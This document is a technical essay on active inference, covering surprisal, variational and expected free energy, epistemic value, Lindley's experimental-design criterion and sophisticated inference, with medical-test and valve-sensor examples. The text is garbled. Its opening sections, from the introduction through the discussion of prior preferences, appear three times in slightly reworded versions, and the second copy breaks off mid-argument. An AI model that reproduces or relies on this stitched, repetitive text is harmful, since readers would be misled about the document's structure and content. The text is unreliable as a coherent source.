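# Epistemic value, the dark-room problem and niche construction in active inference

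## Surprise, free energy and choosing what to observe

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that comes mainly from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, an agent, such as an animal, a person or a robot, has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and acts so that its observations are unsurprising under that model.

Curiosity is hard to explain if agents act to avoid surprise. Animals and people go out of their way to investigate things they do not understand, and critics object that an agent that consistently avoided surprise would find a dark room and stay there. Defenders answer that agents do not expect to live in a dark room, and that expected free energy, the score by which they choose actions, also rewards gaining information. But an agent can get unsurprising observations either by learning how the world is or by changing the world until its predictions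 come true, as organisms do when they reshape their habitats (niche construction). The difference would matter a good deal in a system that chooses scientific experiments, because a chemist wants the system to learn about a sample rather than make the sample easier to predict.

### A test, a patient and a model

A small example from *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) illustrates most of the vocabulary. One percent of people have a disease. A test for it comes out positive for 95 percent of people who have the disease and 15 percent of people who don't.

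Whether the patient is sick is a *hidden state*, a fact about the world that the doctor cannot see directly. The test result is an *observation*. The doctor's *generative model* is the joint probability of hidden states and observations, given here by the three percentages taken together. It is called generative because it can be used to simulate patients and their results. The *generative process* is whatever actually produces the results, including the patient's blood, the chemistry of the kit and any storage fault, such as a failed fridge. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018) points out that an agent has access only to its observations, so the model can differ from the process without the doctor knowing it.

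The *posterior* is the probability of the hidden state after the observation. After a positive result, the probability that the person is sick is only about 6 percent, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive. Finally, a *policy* is a sequence of actions the agent is considering, such as "test again, then treat if the result is still positive". In this field, an agent's "beliefs" are probability distributions such as the posterior, and the word doesn't imply consciousness.

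### Surprisal and the bound on it

The *surprisal* of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under a model, −ln p(o). In the example, 15.8 percent of all tests come out positive, so a positive result has a surprisal of 1.85 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and a negative one has a surprisal of 0.17 nats. "Surprise" in this literature usually means surprisal. It always depends on a model, so a doctor who believed that an epidemic was under way would find the same positive result less surprising.

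*Entropy* is average surprisal. It is 0.44 for the result of this test, compared with 0.69 for a fair coin and zero for a test that always gives the same answer. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The divergence of the doctor's posterior of 6 percent from the initial 1 percent is about 0.06. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.03, because the divergence depends on their order.

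To work out the surprisal of an observation, an agent has to add up the joint probability p(o, s) over every hidden state s that could have produced it. For a patient who is either sick or healthy this is trivial. For everything that might lie behind what a mouse sees, it is hopeless. Statisticians get round the difficulty by bringing in a second distribution, q(s), which stands for the agent's current beliefs about the hidden state and can take any convenient form. They multiply and divide by it inside the sum:

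−ln p(o) = −ln Σ q(s) · [p(o, s) / q(s)]

The sum is now an average taken under q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (this is Jensen's inequality), and with the minus sign in front the relation turns round:

−ln p(o) ≤ −Σ q(s) · ln [p(o, s) / q(s)] = F

F is the *variational free energy*. The agent has its model and its beliefs, so it can calculate F even where the surprisal is out of reach. A little rearranging gives the exact size of the gap:

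F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

The gap is the divergence between what the agent believes and what it ought to believe given the observation. Suppose a doctor sees the positive result and concludes, as many people do, that the patient is 95 percent likely to be sick. F is 4.32 for that belief. It falls to 1.85 for the correct belief of 6 percent, which is the surprisal and the lowest value any belief can give for this result.

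A different observation can lower surprise. Friston, Kilner and Harrison (2006), in *A free energy principle for the brain*, identified the two ways of lowering free energy with perception and action. A system perceives when it changes the distribution it encodes, and acts when it changes how it samples its environment. Bruineberg and colleagues give the example of a man under a shower that is too hot. He can easily infer the cause of what he feels, so his beliefs are already as good as they will get. But standing under scalding water is very improbable under his model of his own life, so he reaches for the tap.

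### A principle about things that last, and a recipe for agents

The usual argument for why living things should keep their surprisal low starts from the fact that they survive only in a small range of conditions. Human core temperature stays near 37 °C, and a reading of 29 or 41 °C is both rare and a sign of danger. A body that keeps its surprisal low under the distribution of readings characteristic of living people stays in conditions it can survive. Since average surprisal over a long time is entropy, it also keeps the entropy of its states low.

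Friston generalized this idea into the *free energy principle*, which concerns any system that persists. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) presents it as the answer to the question "if things exist, what must they do?" The paper likens it to the principle of least action in physics and accepts that, as mathematics, it cannot be false in the way a theory about animals can. Committing to a particular generative model for a particular animal does produce a theory that data could refute. De Vries similarly says that, under suitable assumptions, one can describe persisting systems *as if* they minimized free energy, which leaves open whether any brain computes F.

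*Active inference*, as an engineer would use the term, is a method for building an agent. The engineer writes down a generative model, specifies what the agent should prefer, and has it update its beliefs by minimizing F and choose among policies by their expected free energy. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, complains that people usually conflate this method with the free energy principle. Kenny separates them by deriving both perception and action from a single divergence, using standard approximation methods and without assuming the principle. I think it follows that the method and the principle need separate evidence.

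## Surprise, free energy and choosing what to observe

Active inference is a theory of perception and action developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, an agent (such as an animal, a person or a robot) has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and acts to make its observations unsurprising under that model.

Curiosity is hard to explain if agents act to avoid surprise. Animals and people seek out things they do not understand, and critics object that an agent that consistently avoided surprise would find a dark room and stay there. Defenders answer that agents do not expect to live in dark rooms, and that the score they use to choose actions, the expected free energy, also favors actions that provide information. However, an agent can make its observations less surprising either by learning about the world or by changing the world to match its predictions, much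 as organisms reshape their habitats (which biologists call niche construction). The difference would matter a good deal in a system that chooses scientific experiments, because a chemist wants the system to learn about a sample, not just make the sample easier to predict.

### A test, a patient and a model

A small example from *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) illustrates most of the vocabulary. One percent of people have a certain disease. A test for it is positive for 95 percent of people who have the disease and 15 percent of people who don't.

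Whether the patient is sick is a *hidden state*, a fact the doctor cannot see directly. The test result is an *observation*. The doctor's *generative model* is the joint probability of hidden states and observations. Here it follows from the three percentages, which anyone could use to generate imaginary patients with imaginary results. The *generative process* is what actually produces the results, including the patient's blood, the chemistry of the kit and perhaps a fridge that failed. As Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) point out in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, an agent has access only to its observations, so the model and the process can differ without the doctor knowing it.

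The *posterior* is the probability of the hidden state given the observation. After a positive result, the probability of being sick is only about 6 percent, because healthy people with a false positive far outnumber the few who are sick. A *policy* is a sequence of actions that the agent considers, such as "test again, then treat if the result is still positive". In this field, an agent's beliefs are probability distributions such as the posterior, and the word does not imply consciousness.

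### Surprisal and the bound on it

The *surprisal* of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under a model, −ln p(o). In the example, 15.8 percent of tests come out positive, so a positive result has a surprisal of 1.85 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and a negative one has a surprisal of 0.17 nats. "Surprise" in this literature usually means surprisal. Because it depends on the model, the same positive result would be less surprising to a doctor who believed that an epidemic was under way.

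*Entropy* is average surprisal. It is 0.44 for the result of this test, compared with 0.69 for a fair coin and zero for a test that always gives the same answer. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average log ratio of the first distribution's probabilities to the second's, with the average taken under the first. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. The divergence of the doctor's posterior of 6 percent from the initial 1 percent is about 0.06. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.03.

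To work out the surprisal of an observation, an agent has to add up the joint probability p(o, s) over every hidden state s that could have produced it. For a patient who is either sick or healthy this is trivial. For everything that might lie behind what a mouse sees, it is hopeless. Statisticians get round the difficulty by bringing in a second distribution, q(s), which stands for the agent's current beliefs about the hidden state and can take any convenient form. They multiply and divide by it inside the sum:

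−ln p(o) = −ln Σ q(s) · [p(o, s) / q(s)]

The sum is now an average under q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (this is Jensen's inequality), and with the minus sign in front the relation turns round:

−ln p(o) ≤ −Σ q(s) · ln [p(o, s) / q(s)] = F

F is the *variational free energy*. The agent has its model and its beliefs, so it can calculate F even where the surprisal is out of reach. A little rearranging gives the exact size of the gap:

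F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

The gap is the divergence between what the agent believes and what it should believe given the observation. Suppose a doctor sees the positive result and concludes, by a common mistake, that the patient is 95 percent likely to be sick. F is then 4.32. With the correct 6 percent, F falls to 1.85, which is the surprisal, and no change in belief can lower it further.

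A system can lower its surprise by changing what it observes. *A free energy principle for the brain* (Friston, Kilner and Harrison, 2006) identifies the two routes to lower free energy with perception and action. A system perceives when it changes the distribution it encodes, and acts when it changes how it samples its environment. Bruineberg and colleagues give the example of a man under a shower that is too hot. He can easily infer the cause of what he feels, so better beliefs will not help him. But standing under scalding water is very improbable under his model of his own life, so he reaches for the tap.

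### A principle about things that last, and a recipe for agents

The usual argument for keeping surprisal low starts from the fact that living bodies survive only in a small range of conditions. Human core temperature, for example, stays near 37 °C, and a reading of 29 or 41 °C is both rare and a sign of danger. A body that keeps its surprisal low under the distribution of readings characteristic of living people stays where it can live. Since average surprisal over a long time is entropy, it also keeps the entropy of its states low.

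Friston generalized this thought into the *free energy principle*, which concerns any system that persists. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) present it as the answer to "if things exist, what must they do?" They compare it to the principle of least action in physics and accept that, as mathematics, it is not open to refutation. But data could refute a theory that specifies a particular generative model for a particular animal. De Vries is also careful, saying only that, under suitable assumptions, one can describe persisting systems *as if* they minimized free energy, which leaves open whether any brain computes F.

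In engineering, *active inference* is a method for building an agent. The designer writes down a generative model and specifies what the agent should prefer. The agent then updates its beliefs by minimizing F and chooses among policies by their expected free energy. Kenny (2025) writes in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* that people usually conflate this method with the free energy principle. The paper separates the two by deriving both perception and action from a single divergence, using standard approximation methods and no appeal to the principle. A robot that runs well on the method is therefore no evidence about bacteria, and the principle, which is close to a truism about things that persist, doesn't guarantee that the robot will explore.

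Both have older roots. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz treated perception as unconscious inference. In 1995, Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that learns by minimizing variational free energy, so called because its formula has the same form as one in thermodynamics. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, trace the history from there to Friston, who initially used the quantity to interpret responses in the cortex. The 2006 paper added action, and later work added policies and planning.

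### Predicted, or wanted

Most theories of choice represent an agent's goals as rewards or utilities, but active inference represents them, like the agent's beliefs, as a probability distribution. This distribution, called the agent's *prior preferences*, gives high probability to the observations the agent is supposed to seek. To convert utilities into preferences, Sajid and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, make the probability of an outcome proportional to the exponential of its utility, so an outcome worth two units more than another is about 7.4 times as probable. Someone still has to choose the numbers, and Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, found that researchers had paid hardly any attention to how to do this.

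As a result, "expected" has two meanings. Suppose a patient has had a temperature of 41 °C for three days. A nurse guessing the next reading would say 41, and given the earlier readings, 41 would have low surprisal. It would still have very high surprisal under the distribution characteristic of healthy bodies. The patient expects 41 in the sense of predicting it, and 37 in the sense of wanting or needing it. Writers on active inference often merge the two meanings, sometimes openly. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, a 2014 review, describes goals as outcomes "we realistically expect (hope) that we can reach".

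Some defenders hold that nothing is lost by this. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) disagree with Friston and two co-authors, whom they quote as saying that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

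## Surprise, free energy and choosing what to observe

Active inference is a theory of perception and action developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, an agent (an animal, a person or a robot) has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and acts so that its observations are unsurprising under that model.

Curiosity is hard to reconcile with avoiding surprise. Animals and people seek out things they do not understand, and critics object that an agent that consistently avoided surprise would find a dark room and stay in it. Defenders answer that agents expect things other than a dark room, and that expected free energy, the score they use to choose actions, also rewards gaining information. An agent can make its observations unsurprising by learning about the world, but also by changing the world until its predictions come true, much as organisms reshape their habitats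 (niche construction). The difference would matter a good deal in a system that chooses scientific experiments, because a chemist wants the system to learn about a sample rather than make the sample easier to predict.

### A test, a patient and a model

A small example from *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) illustrates most of the vocabulary. In it, one percent of people have a disease. A test for the disease comes out positive for 95 percent of the people who have it and 15 percent of those who don't.

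Whether the patient is sick is a *hidden state*, which the doctor cannot see directly. The test result is an *observation*. The doctor's *generative model* is the joint probability of hidden states and observations. Here it follows from the three percentages, which are enough to simulate patients and their test results. The *generative process* is what actually produces the results, including the patient's blood, the kit's chemistry and perhaps faulty refrigeration. The model can differ from the process without the doctor knowing, because an agent has access only to its observations (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018, *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*).

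The *posterior* is the probability of the hidden state given the observation. After a positive result, the posterior probability of being sick is only about 6 percent, because healthy people with a false positive far outnumber the few who are sick. A *policy* is a sequence of actions an agent considers, such as "test again, then treat if the result is still positive". In this field, an agent's "beliefs" are probability distributions like the posterior, and they need not be conscious.

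### Surprisal and the bound on it

The *surprisal* of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under a model, −ln p(o). "Surprise" in this literature usually means this number. In the example, 15.8 percent of all tests come out positive, so a positive result has a surprisal of 1.85 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and a negative one has 0.17 nats. Surprisal always depends on the model, so a doctor who believed that an epidemic was under way would find the same positive result less surprising.

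*Entropy* is average surprisal. It is 0.44 for the result of this test, compared with 0.69 for a fair coin and zero for a test that always gives the same answer. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first's probabilities to the second's. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. With the doctor's posterior of 6 percent as the first distribution and the initial 1 percent as the second, it is about 0.06. Swapping them changes it to 0.03.

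To work out the surprisal of an observation, an agent has to add up the joint probability p(o, s) over every hidden state s that could have produced it. For a patient who is either sick or healthy this is trivial. For everything that might lie behind what a mouse sees, it is hopeless. Statisticians get round the difficulty by bringing in a second distribution, q(s), which stands for the agent's current beliefs about the hidden state and can take any convenient form. They multiply and divide by it inside the sum:

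−ln p(o) = −ln Σ q(s) · [p(o, s) / q(s)]

The sum is now an average under q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (this is Jensen's inequality), and with the minus sign in front the relation turns round:

−ln p(o) ≤ −Σ q(s) · ln [p(o, s) / q(s)] = F

F is the *variational free energy*. The agent has its model and its beliefs, so it can calculate F even where the surprisal is out of reach. A little rearranging gives the exact size of the gap:

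F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

The gap is the divergence between what the agent believes and what it ought to believe given the observation. Suppose a doctor sees the positive result and makes the common mistake of concluding that the patient is 95 percent likely to be sick. F is then 4.32. With the correct belief of 6 percent, F falls to 1.85, which is the surprisal, and no change in belief can lower it further.

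A different observation can reduce surprise. Friston, Kilner and Harrison (2006), in *A free energy principle for the brain*, matched the two routes to perception and action. A system perceives when it changes the distribution it encodes, and acts when it changes how it samples its environment. Bruineberg and colleagues give the example of a man under a shower that is too hot. He can easily infer the cause of what he feels, so better beliefs will not help him. But standing under scalding water is very improbable under his model of his own life, so he reaches for the tap.

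### A principle about things that last, and a recipe for agents

The usual argument for keeping surprisal low starts from the fact that living bodies survive only in a small range of conditions. Human core temperature stays near 37 °C, and a reading of 29 or 41 is both rare and a sign of danger. If a body keeps its surprisal low under the distribution of readings characteristic of living people, it stays in conditions where it can live. Average surprisal over a long time is entropy, so such a body also keeps the entropy of its states low.

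Friston generalized this idea into the *free energy principle*, which concerns any system that persists. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) present it as the answer to the question "if things exist, what must they do?" They liken it to the principle of least action in physics and accept that, as mathematics, it cannot be refuted. Data could, however, refute a particular generative model proposed for a particular animal. De Vries likewise claims only that, under suitable assumptions, we can describe persisting systems *as if* they minimized free energy, which leaves open whether any brain computes F.

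In engineering, *active inference* is a method for building an agent. The designer writes down a generative model and specifies what the agent should prefer. The agent then updates its beliefs by minimizing F and chooses among policies by their expected free energy. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) argues that people usually conflate this method with the free energy principle. It separates the two by deriving both perception and action from a single divergence, using standard approximation methods and without appealing to the principle. A robot that works well using this method is therefore no evidence about how bacteria work. The principle, a near-truism about things that persist, also doesn't guarantee that the robot will explore.

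Both have older roots. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz treated perception as unconscious inference. In 1995, Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that learns by minimizing variational free energy, which is named after a thermodynamic quantity with a similar formula. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) traces the use of variational free energy from there to Friston, who first used it to interpret responses in the cortex. The 2006 paper added action, and later work added policies and planning.

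### Predicted, or wanted

Most theories of choice represent an agent's goals as rewards or utilities. Active inference represents them, like beliefs, as a probability distribution. This distribution, the agent's *prior preferences*, gives high probability to the observations the agent is supposed to seek. Sajid and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, convert utilities into preferences by making the probability of an outcome proportional to the exponential of its utility, so an outcome worth two units more than another is about 7.4 times as probable. Someone still has to choose these values, and Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, remark that researchers have given hardly any attention to how.

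The word "expected" now has two meanings. If a patient has had a temperature of 41 °C for three days, a nurse would expect the next reading to be 41 too. That reading would have a low surprisal given the evidence, but a very high one under the distribution characteristic of healthy bodies. Writers on active inference often use both senses at once, sometimes openly. The 2014 review *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, for example, describes goals as the outcomes "we realistically expect (hope) that we can reach".

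Some defenders see no loss in this. Friston and two co-authors wrote in 2020 that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions", a line that Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) quote and dispute in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*. They argue that a belief does its job when it changes to fit the world, whereas a desire does its job when the world changes to fit it, so a single state cannot represent both that my hand is at my side and that I would like it to be round a mug. The standard reply is that the agent gives the prediction "I am holding the mug" a very high weight and reduces the weight of the evidence against it until the movement has made the prediction true. But then the agent should sense its arm poorly during the movement, and people whose reach meets an unexpected disturbance correct it midway. More recently, Krupnik (2025), in *Born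 to act*, defends the theory by treating desire as a layered inference that starts from the agent's own emotional state and ends in how firmly it commits to a policy.

The objection applies most strongly to the claim that everything in the mind is prediction. It applies less to the usual planning agents, because their designers specify what the agent predicts and what it prefers as two separate distributions. Gottwald and Braun have a different worry about these agents, which is that no first principle determines how to combine the two distributions into the single quantity the agent minimizes, and the published proposals behave differently even in simple grid worlds. "The agent minimizes surprise" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which distribution the surprise is calculated under.

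Preferences also change what an agent does with evidence. Bruineberg and colleagues observe that an active inference agent without preferences behaves like a scientist who probes the world to learn its structure, while one with preferences behaves like a "crooked scientist" who expects a certain result and intervenes until it occurs.

### Lindley's criterion

Statisticians had a way of choosing observations for their information alone long before Friston. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, considered problems where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", and proposed to score an experiment by the information it should provide. An *experiment selector*, a system that picks the next measurement by scoring the candidates, can apply this directly. It starts from a prior distribution over the unknown quantity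 θ. For each candidate it runs through the results y that its model allows, works out the posterior that each would leave, and averages the fall in entropy:

expected information gain = H[p(θ)] − average over y of H[p(θ | y)]

It then makes the measurement with the highest score, updates its beliefs and starts again. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) shows that this score is both the average divergence of the posterior from the prior and the mutual information between the result and θ. In active inference, the corresponding term is called *epistemic value*.

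The medical test shows why the averaging matters. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 1 percent to 6 percent, which is closer to even odds, so the doctor becomes *less* certain and the entropy of the doctor's belief rises from 0.06 to 0.23 nats. A negative result, which is much more common, lowers it to 0.005. On average, the test reduces entropy by 0.016 nats. For a patient whose chance of disease is one in two, the same test reduces it by 0.38 nats on average, more than twenty times as much, so a selector with one kit left would use it on that patient.

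José Bernardo, rather than Lindley, justified the criterion from a theory of rational decision, in 1979, according to *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024). The criterion is still widely used, according to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026). It contains no preference about how the experiment should turn out, so a selector that uses it does not favour experiments because they are likely to give a welcome result. But it depends on the selector's generative model at every step. Rainforth and colleagues warn that the method works only as well as that model matches the process that produces the data, and that simpler rules can do better when nobody can build an accurate model. For example, if the fridge had failed and the kit were worthless, the selector would still give the patient at even odds a score of 0.38.

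## How expected free energy scores information

Lindley's criterion ranks experiments by expected information alone, which is not enough for an animal that also has to eat. *Active inference and epistemic value* (Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, 2015) combines information and preferences in one score for policies, the *expected free energy* G, where lower is better. G equals the extrinsic cost of a policy minus its epistemic value, so a policy can score well because it is expected to lead to preferred observations or to teach the agent something. The two terms have equal weight, so one nat of information offsets one nat of extrinsic cost.

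### One step ahead, line by line

For a single future moment under a policy π, an agent's generative model gives q(s | π), the predicted distribution over hidden states, and p(o | s), the probability of each observation given the state. Their product is the joint prediction q(o, s | π). Summing the product over states gives the predicted observations, q(o | π), and Bayes' rule gives q(s | o, π), the belief the agent would hold after each possible observation. The designer adds the prior preferences, p̃(o), where the tilde distinguishes preferred observations from predicted ones.

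Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, and Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, start from the same definition. E stands for an average over the joint prediction:

G(π) = E( ln q(s | π) − ln p̃(o, s) )

The second distribution, p̃(o, s), is a biased version of the agent's model, in which preferred observations replace predicted ones: p̃(o, s) = p̃(o) · q(s | o, π). Putting this in and splitting the logarithm gives

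G(π) = E( ln q(s | π) − ln q(s | o, π) − ln p̃(o) )

The last term is the extrinsic cost, the average surprisal of the predicted observations under the preferences. The other two compare the agent's belief before the observation with its belief afterwards. For any one observation they average out to minus the divergence of the later belief from the earlier one, so

G(π) = −E( ln p̃(o) ) − E( KL[q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π)] )

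G(π) = extrinsic cost − epistemic value

The other decomposition comes from writing the joint prediction in two ways, as p(o | s) · q(s | π) and as q(o | π) · q(s | o, π). These are equal, so their logarithms are too, and rearranging gives

ln q(s | π) − ln q(s | o, π) = ln q(o | π) − ln p(o | s)

The left side is the pair of terms that produced the epistemic value. Replacing it with the right side gives

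G(π) = E( ln q(o | π) − ln p̃(o) ) + E( −ln p(o | s) )

G(π) = KL[q(o | π) ‖ p̃(o)] + E( H[p(o | s)] )

G(π) = risk + ambiguity

Risk is how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the noise that would remain in the observations even if the agent knew the state.

The same identity shows that epistemic value is the mutual information between hidden states and observations. It equals H[q(o | π)] − E( H[p(o | s)] ), the uncertainty about what the agent will observe minus the part due only to noise. This is Lindley's measure again, and it remains in the second decomposition. As Corva points out, the first term is part of the risk and the second term is the ambiguity.

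All of this requires q(s | o, π) to be the correct posterior. In practice an agent usually has only an approximate one, and the two decompositions agree only as far as the approximation is accurate. Millidge and colleagues explicitly assume that inference has succeeded. They also dispute that G follows from minimizing free energy, but that objection concerns the formula's origin and doesn't affect the algebra.

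### A sensor that is right nine times in ten

The papers measure information in nats. Bits, which use base-2 logarithms, are easier for yes-or-no questions. One bit is 0.693 nats. Suppose a valve is open or shut, and a sensor reports its position correctly 90 percent of the time.

If the agent starts with even odds, it expects each reading half the time, so the entropy of the reading is 1 bit. Given the position, the entropy of the reading is 0.469 bits, because the sensor errs one time in ten. The epistemic value of looking is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

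Now suppose the agent is already 90 percent sure that the valve is open. It expects the reading "open" 82 percent of the time, so the entropy of the predicted reading is 0.680 bits. The gain falls to 0.211 bits, just as the medical test was worth less for a patient who was probably healthy.

With flat preferences over the two readings, the extrinsic cost is 1 bit whichever reading occurs. At even odds, the first decomposition gives 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 bits. The second gives the same total, because the predicted readings match the preferred ones exactly, making the risk zero, and the ambiguity is 0.469 bits. Two useless sensors, one stuck on "open" and one that gives random readings, help show what the terms do.

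| Sensor and starting belief | Epistemic value | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy | Residual uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, even odds | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| 90% accurate, agent 90% sure | 0.211 | 0.320 | 0.469 | 0.789 | 0.258 |
| Stuck on "open", even odds | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random, even odds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The figure 0.469 appears three times in the first row only because the odds are even and the preferences are flat. In the second row, the quantities differ. The reading there removes less uncertainty than at even odds and also leaves less behind. An agent that minimized residual uncertainty would therefore point its sensor at valves it already knew about, while one that maximized epistemic value would point it at valves it was unsure about.

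The last two rows show that low ambiguity does not guarantee informative observations. The stuck sensor has no ambiguity, yet it gives no information about the valve. *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) gives a common interpretation, that low ambiguity means observations are "uniquely informative" about the hidden states. The stuck sensor scores badly here only because of the risk term, and the risk is high only because the agent has flat preferences over readings. If the agent preferred the reading "open" to "shut" by more than about 2.1 to 1, the stuck sensor would get the better score, and the agent would choose a broken sensor that shows its preferred reading over a working one.

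The score also depends on whether preferences are defined over observations or hidden states. Some papers use hidden states and measure risk as the distance between predicted and preferred states. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, show that this risk equals the risk over observations plus a further divergence, which is zero only if the beliefs the agent would reach after observing match those its preferences imply. Defining preferences over states can lead the agent to choose an uninformative sensor. If it has flat preferences over the valve's position and over which sensor it consults, the risk is the same for every sensor, and they differ only in ambiguity. The stuck sensor has an ambiguity of 0 and the working one 0.469, so the agent consults the stuck one.

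In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues examine whether a single definition can yield all the published versions of G. Starting from risk over observations, they can recover every version, provided that the same likelihood links preferred states to preferred observations as in the agent's model. That condition restricts the preferences an agent can have. In the valve example, even an agent that wanted the valve open with certainty could want the reading "open" only 90 percent of the time, because the sensor misreads an open valve the other 10 percent. Starting from risk over states, they can recover only two of the four versions they consider, and neither is the one with an explicit information gain.

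### States, parameters and whole models

An agent may not know the position of a valve, how reliable the sensor is, or whether the sensor responds to the valve at all rather than to the pressure in the pipe. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) gives each kind of ignorance its own information term in G and adds the terms together.

*Salience* is the expected information gain about hidden states, such as the position of the valve. It is the quantity in the derivation above.

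*Novelty* is the information the agent expects to gain about the model's parameters, such as the sensor's error rate. In the usual discrete models, the agent learns by counting how often each observation has occurred with each state. If a sensor has two readings and the agent has already checked it n times in a given state, one more check in that state yields roughly 1/(2n) nats. After ten checks that is about 0.05 nats, and after a hundred about 0.005. Novelty therefore shrinks as the agent uses the sensor, while salience returns whenever the valve may have moved.

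The third term is the information the agent expects to gain about which model is right. The agent keeps a list of candidate models, gives each a probability, and estimates how far the next observation will shift those probabilities. Refitting every candidate for every imagined observation would be slow, so Friston and colleagues use a shortcut called Bayesian model reduction, which works out the evidence for each candidate from the counts the agent has already collected. In their scheme, which they test on a puzzle with three coloured balls, the agent adopts the leading model once its log odds against the rest pass 16 nats, or about nine million to one. The designer can then multiply the counts in that model by a large number, such as 512, to reduce or nearly eliminate the agent's curiosity about parameters without changing the formula.

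None of these terms covers a possibility that the model leaves out. If the true explanation is not among the model's candidates, an experiment scores no better for pointing towards it.

### Several steps ahead

For a policy with several steps, the standard method computes G for each future moment and adds the results. The agent then assigns each policy a probability proportional to exp(−G), where G is the policy's total in nats. Millidge and colleagues show that this sum depends on treating the agent's beliefs at different moments as independent.

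That assumption can overcount information, as the valve example shows. Suppose the agent starts at even odds, the valve cannot move, and the policy is to read the sensor twice. The sum counts 0.531 bits for each reading, or 1.062 bits in all, although the agent had only 1 bit of uncertainty at the start. In fact, the first reading leaves the agent 90 percent sure, whatever the result, so the second is worth only 0.211 bits and the pair 0.742 bits.

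*Sophisticated inference* fixes this by planning over future beliefs. For each action, the agent considers each observation that might follow, updates its beliefs as if it had received that observation, and scores the next actions from there. It averages those later scores, weighted by the probability of each observation and next action, and adds the average to the first action's score. Repeating this produces a tree of actions and observations that grows very fast, so Friston and colleagues drop branches whose probability falls below a threshold such as 1/16. They compare the recursion to the Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning in engineering and economics, except that it runs over the agent's beliefs about states instead of the states themselves.

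One example is a game with three levers. One of the outer levers pays out and the other takes money away, but the player doesn't know which is which. The middle lever pays nothing but reveals which outer lever wins. A player who commits to an outer lever cannot switch to the other. An agent that adds up expected free energy (G) without updating its imagined beliefs pulls the middle lever first, because the payoffs look equal and only the middle lever is sure to be informative. A sophisticated agent also pulls it first, but for the better reason that it will then be able to choose the winning lever, whatever it learns.

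Friston and colleagues say that the game confounds agents that maximize expected utility, since every sequence of pulls has the same expected payoff. That is true of sequences fixed in advance, but a player who can plan to pull the middle lever and then follow its advice expects to win, and the payoff alone is reason enough to choose that plan. The paper in effect allows for this when it says that, without randomness in the choice of actions, its scheme reduces to an existing form of reinforcement learning that plans over future beliefs with any reward function. The lever game therefore does little to show that an agent needs a separate reward for information. The information term instead adds a motive to learn things that no later choice will depend on.

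The information term also offers a substitute for planning that takes little computation. Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, use G to choose what to present to volunteers in online experiments, where there is no time for a tree search between responses. They accept that scoring a single step is generally worse than looking ahead, but defend the information term as a rule of thumb that keeps the experiment from settling too early on whatever has done well so far.

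### With one term removed

If the preferences are flat, every policy has the same extrinsic value, so the agent chooses by epistemic value alone and follows Lindley's criterion. Sajid and colleagues derive this by setting the logarithm of the preferences to zero. An experiment selector built this way is an ordinary Bayesian one, so what statisticians have learned about such selectors since 1956 applies to it.

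If we instead remove the information term, the agent minimizes extrinsic cost alone, which is the same as maximizing expected utility with the logarithm of the preferences as the utility. Gautheron and colleagues place familiar kinds of experiment at these two extremes. A computerized test that picks the question most revealing of a student's ability is designed only to gain information. A trial that steers patients towards the treatment that seems to be working is designed to produce good outcomes, and G can be used to design one that pursues both goals.

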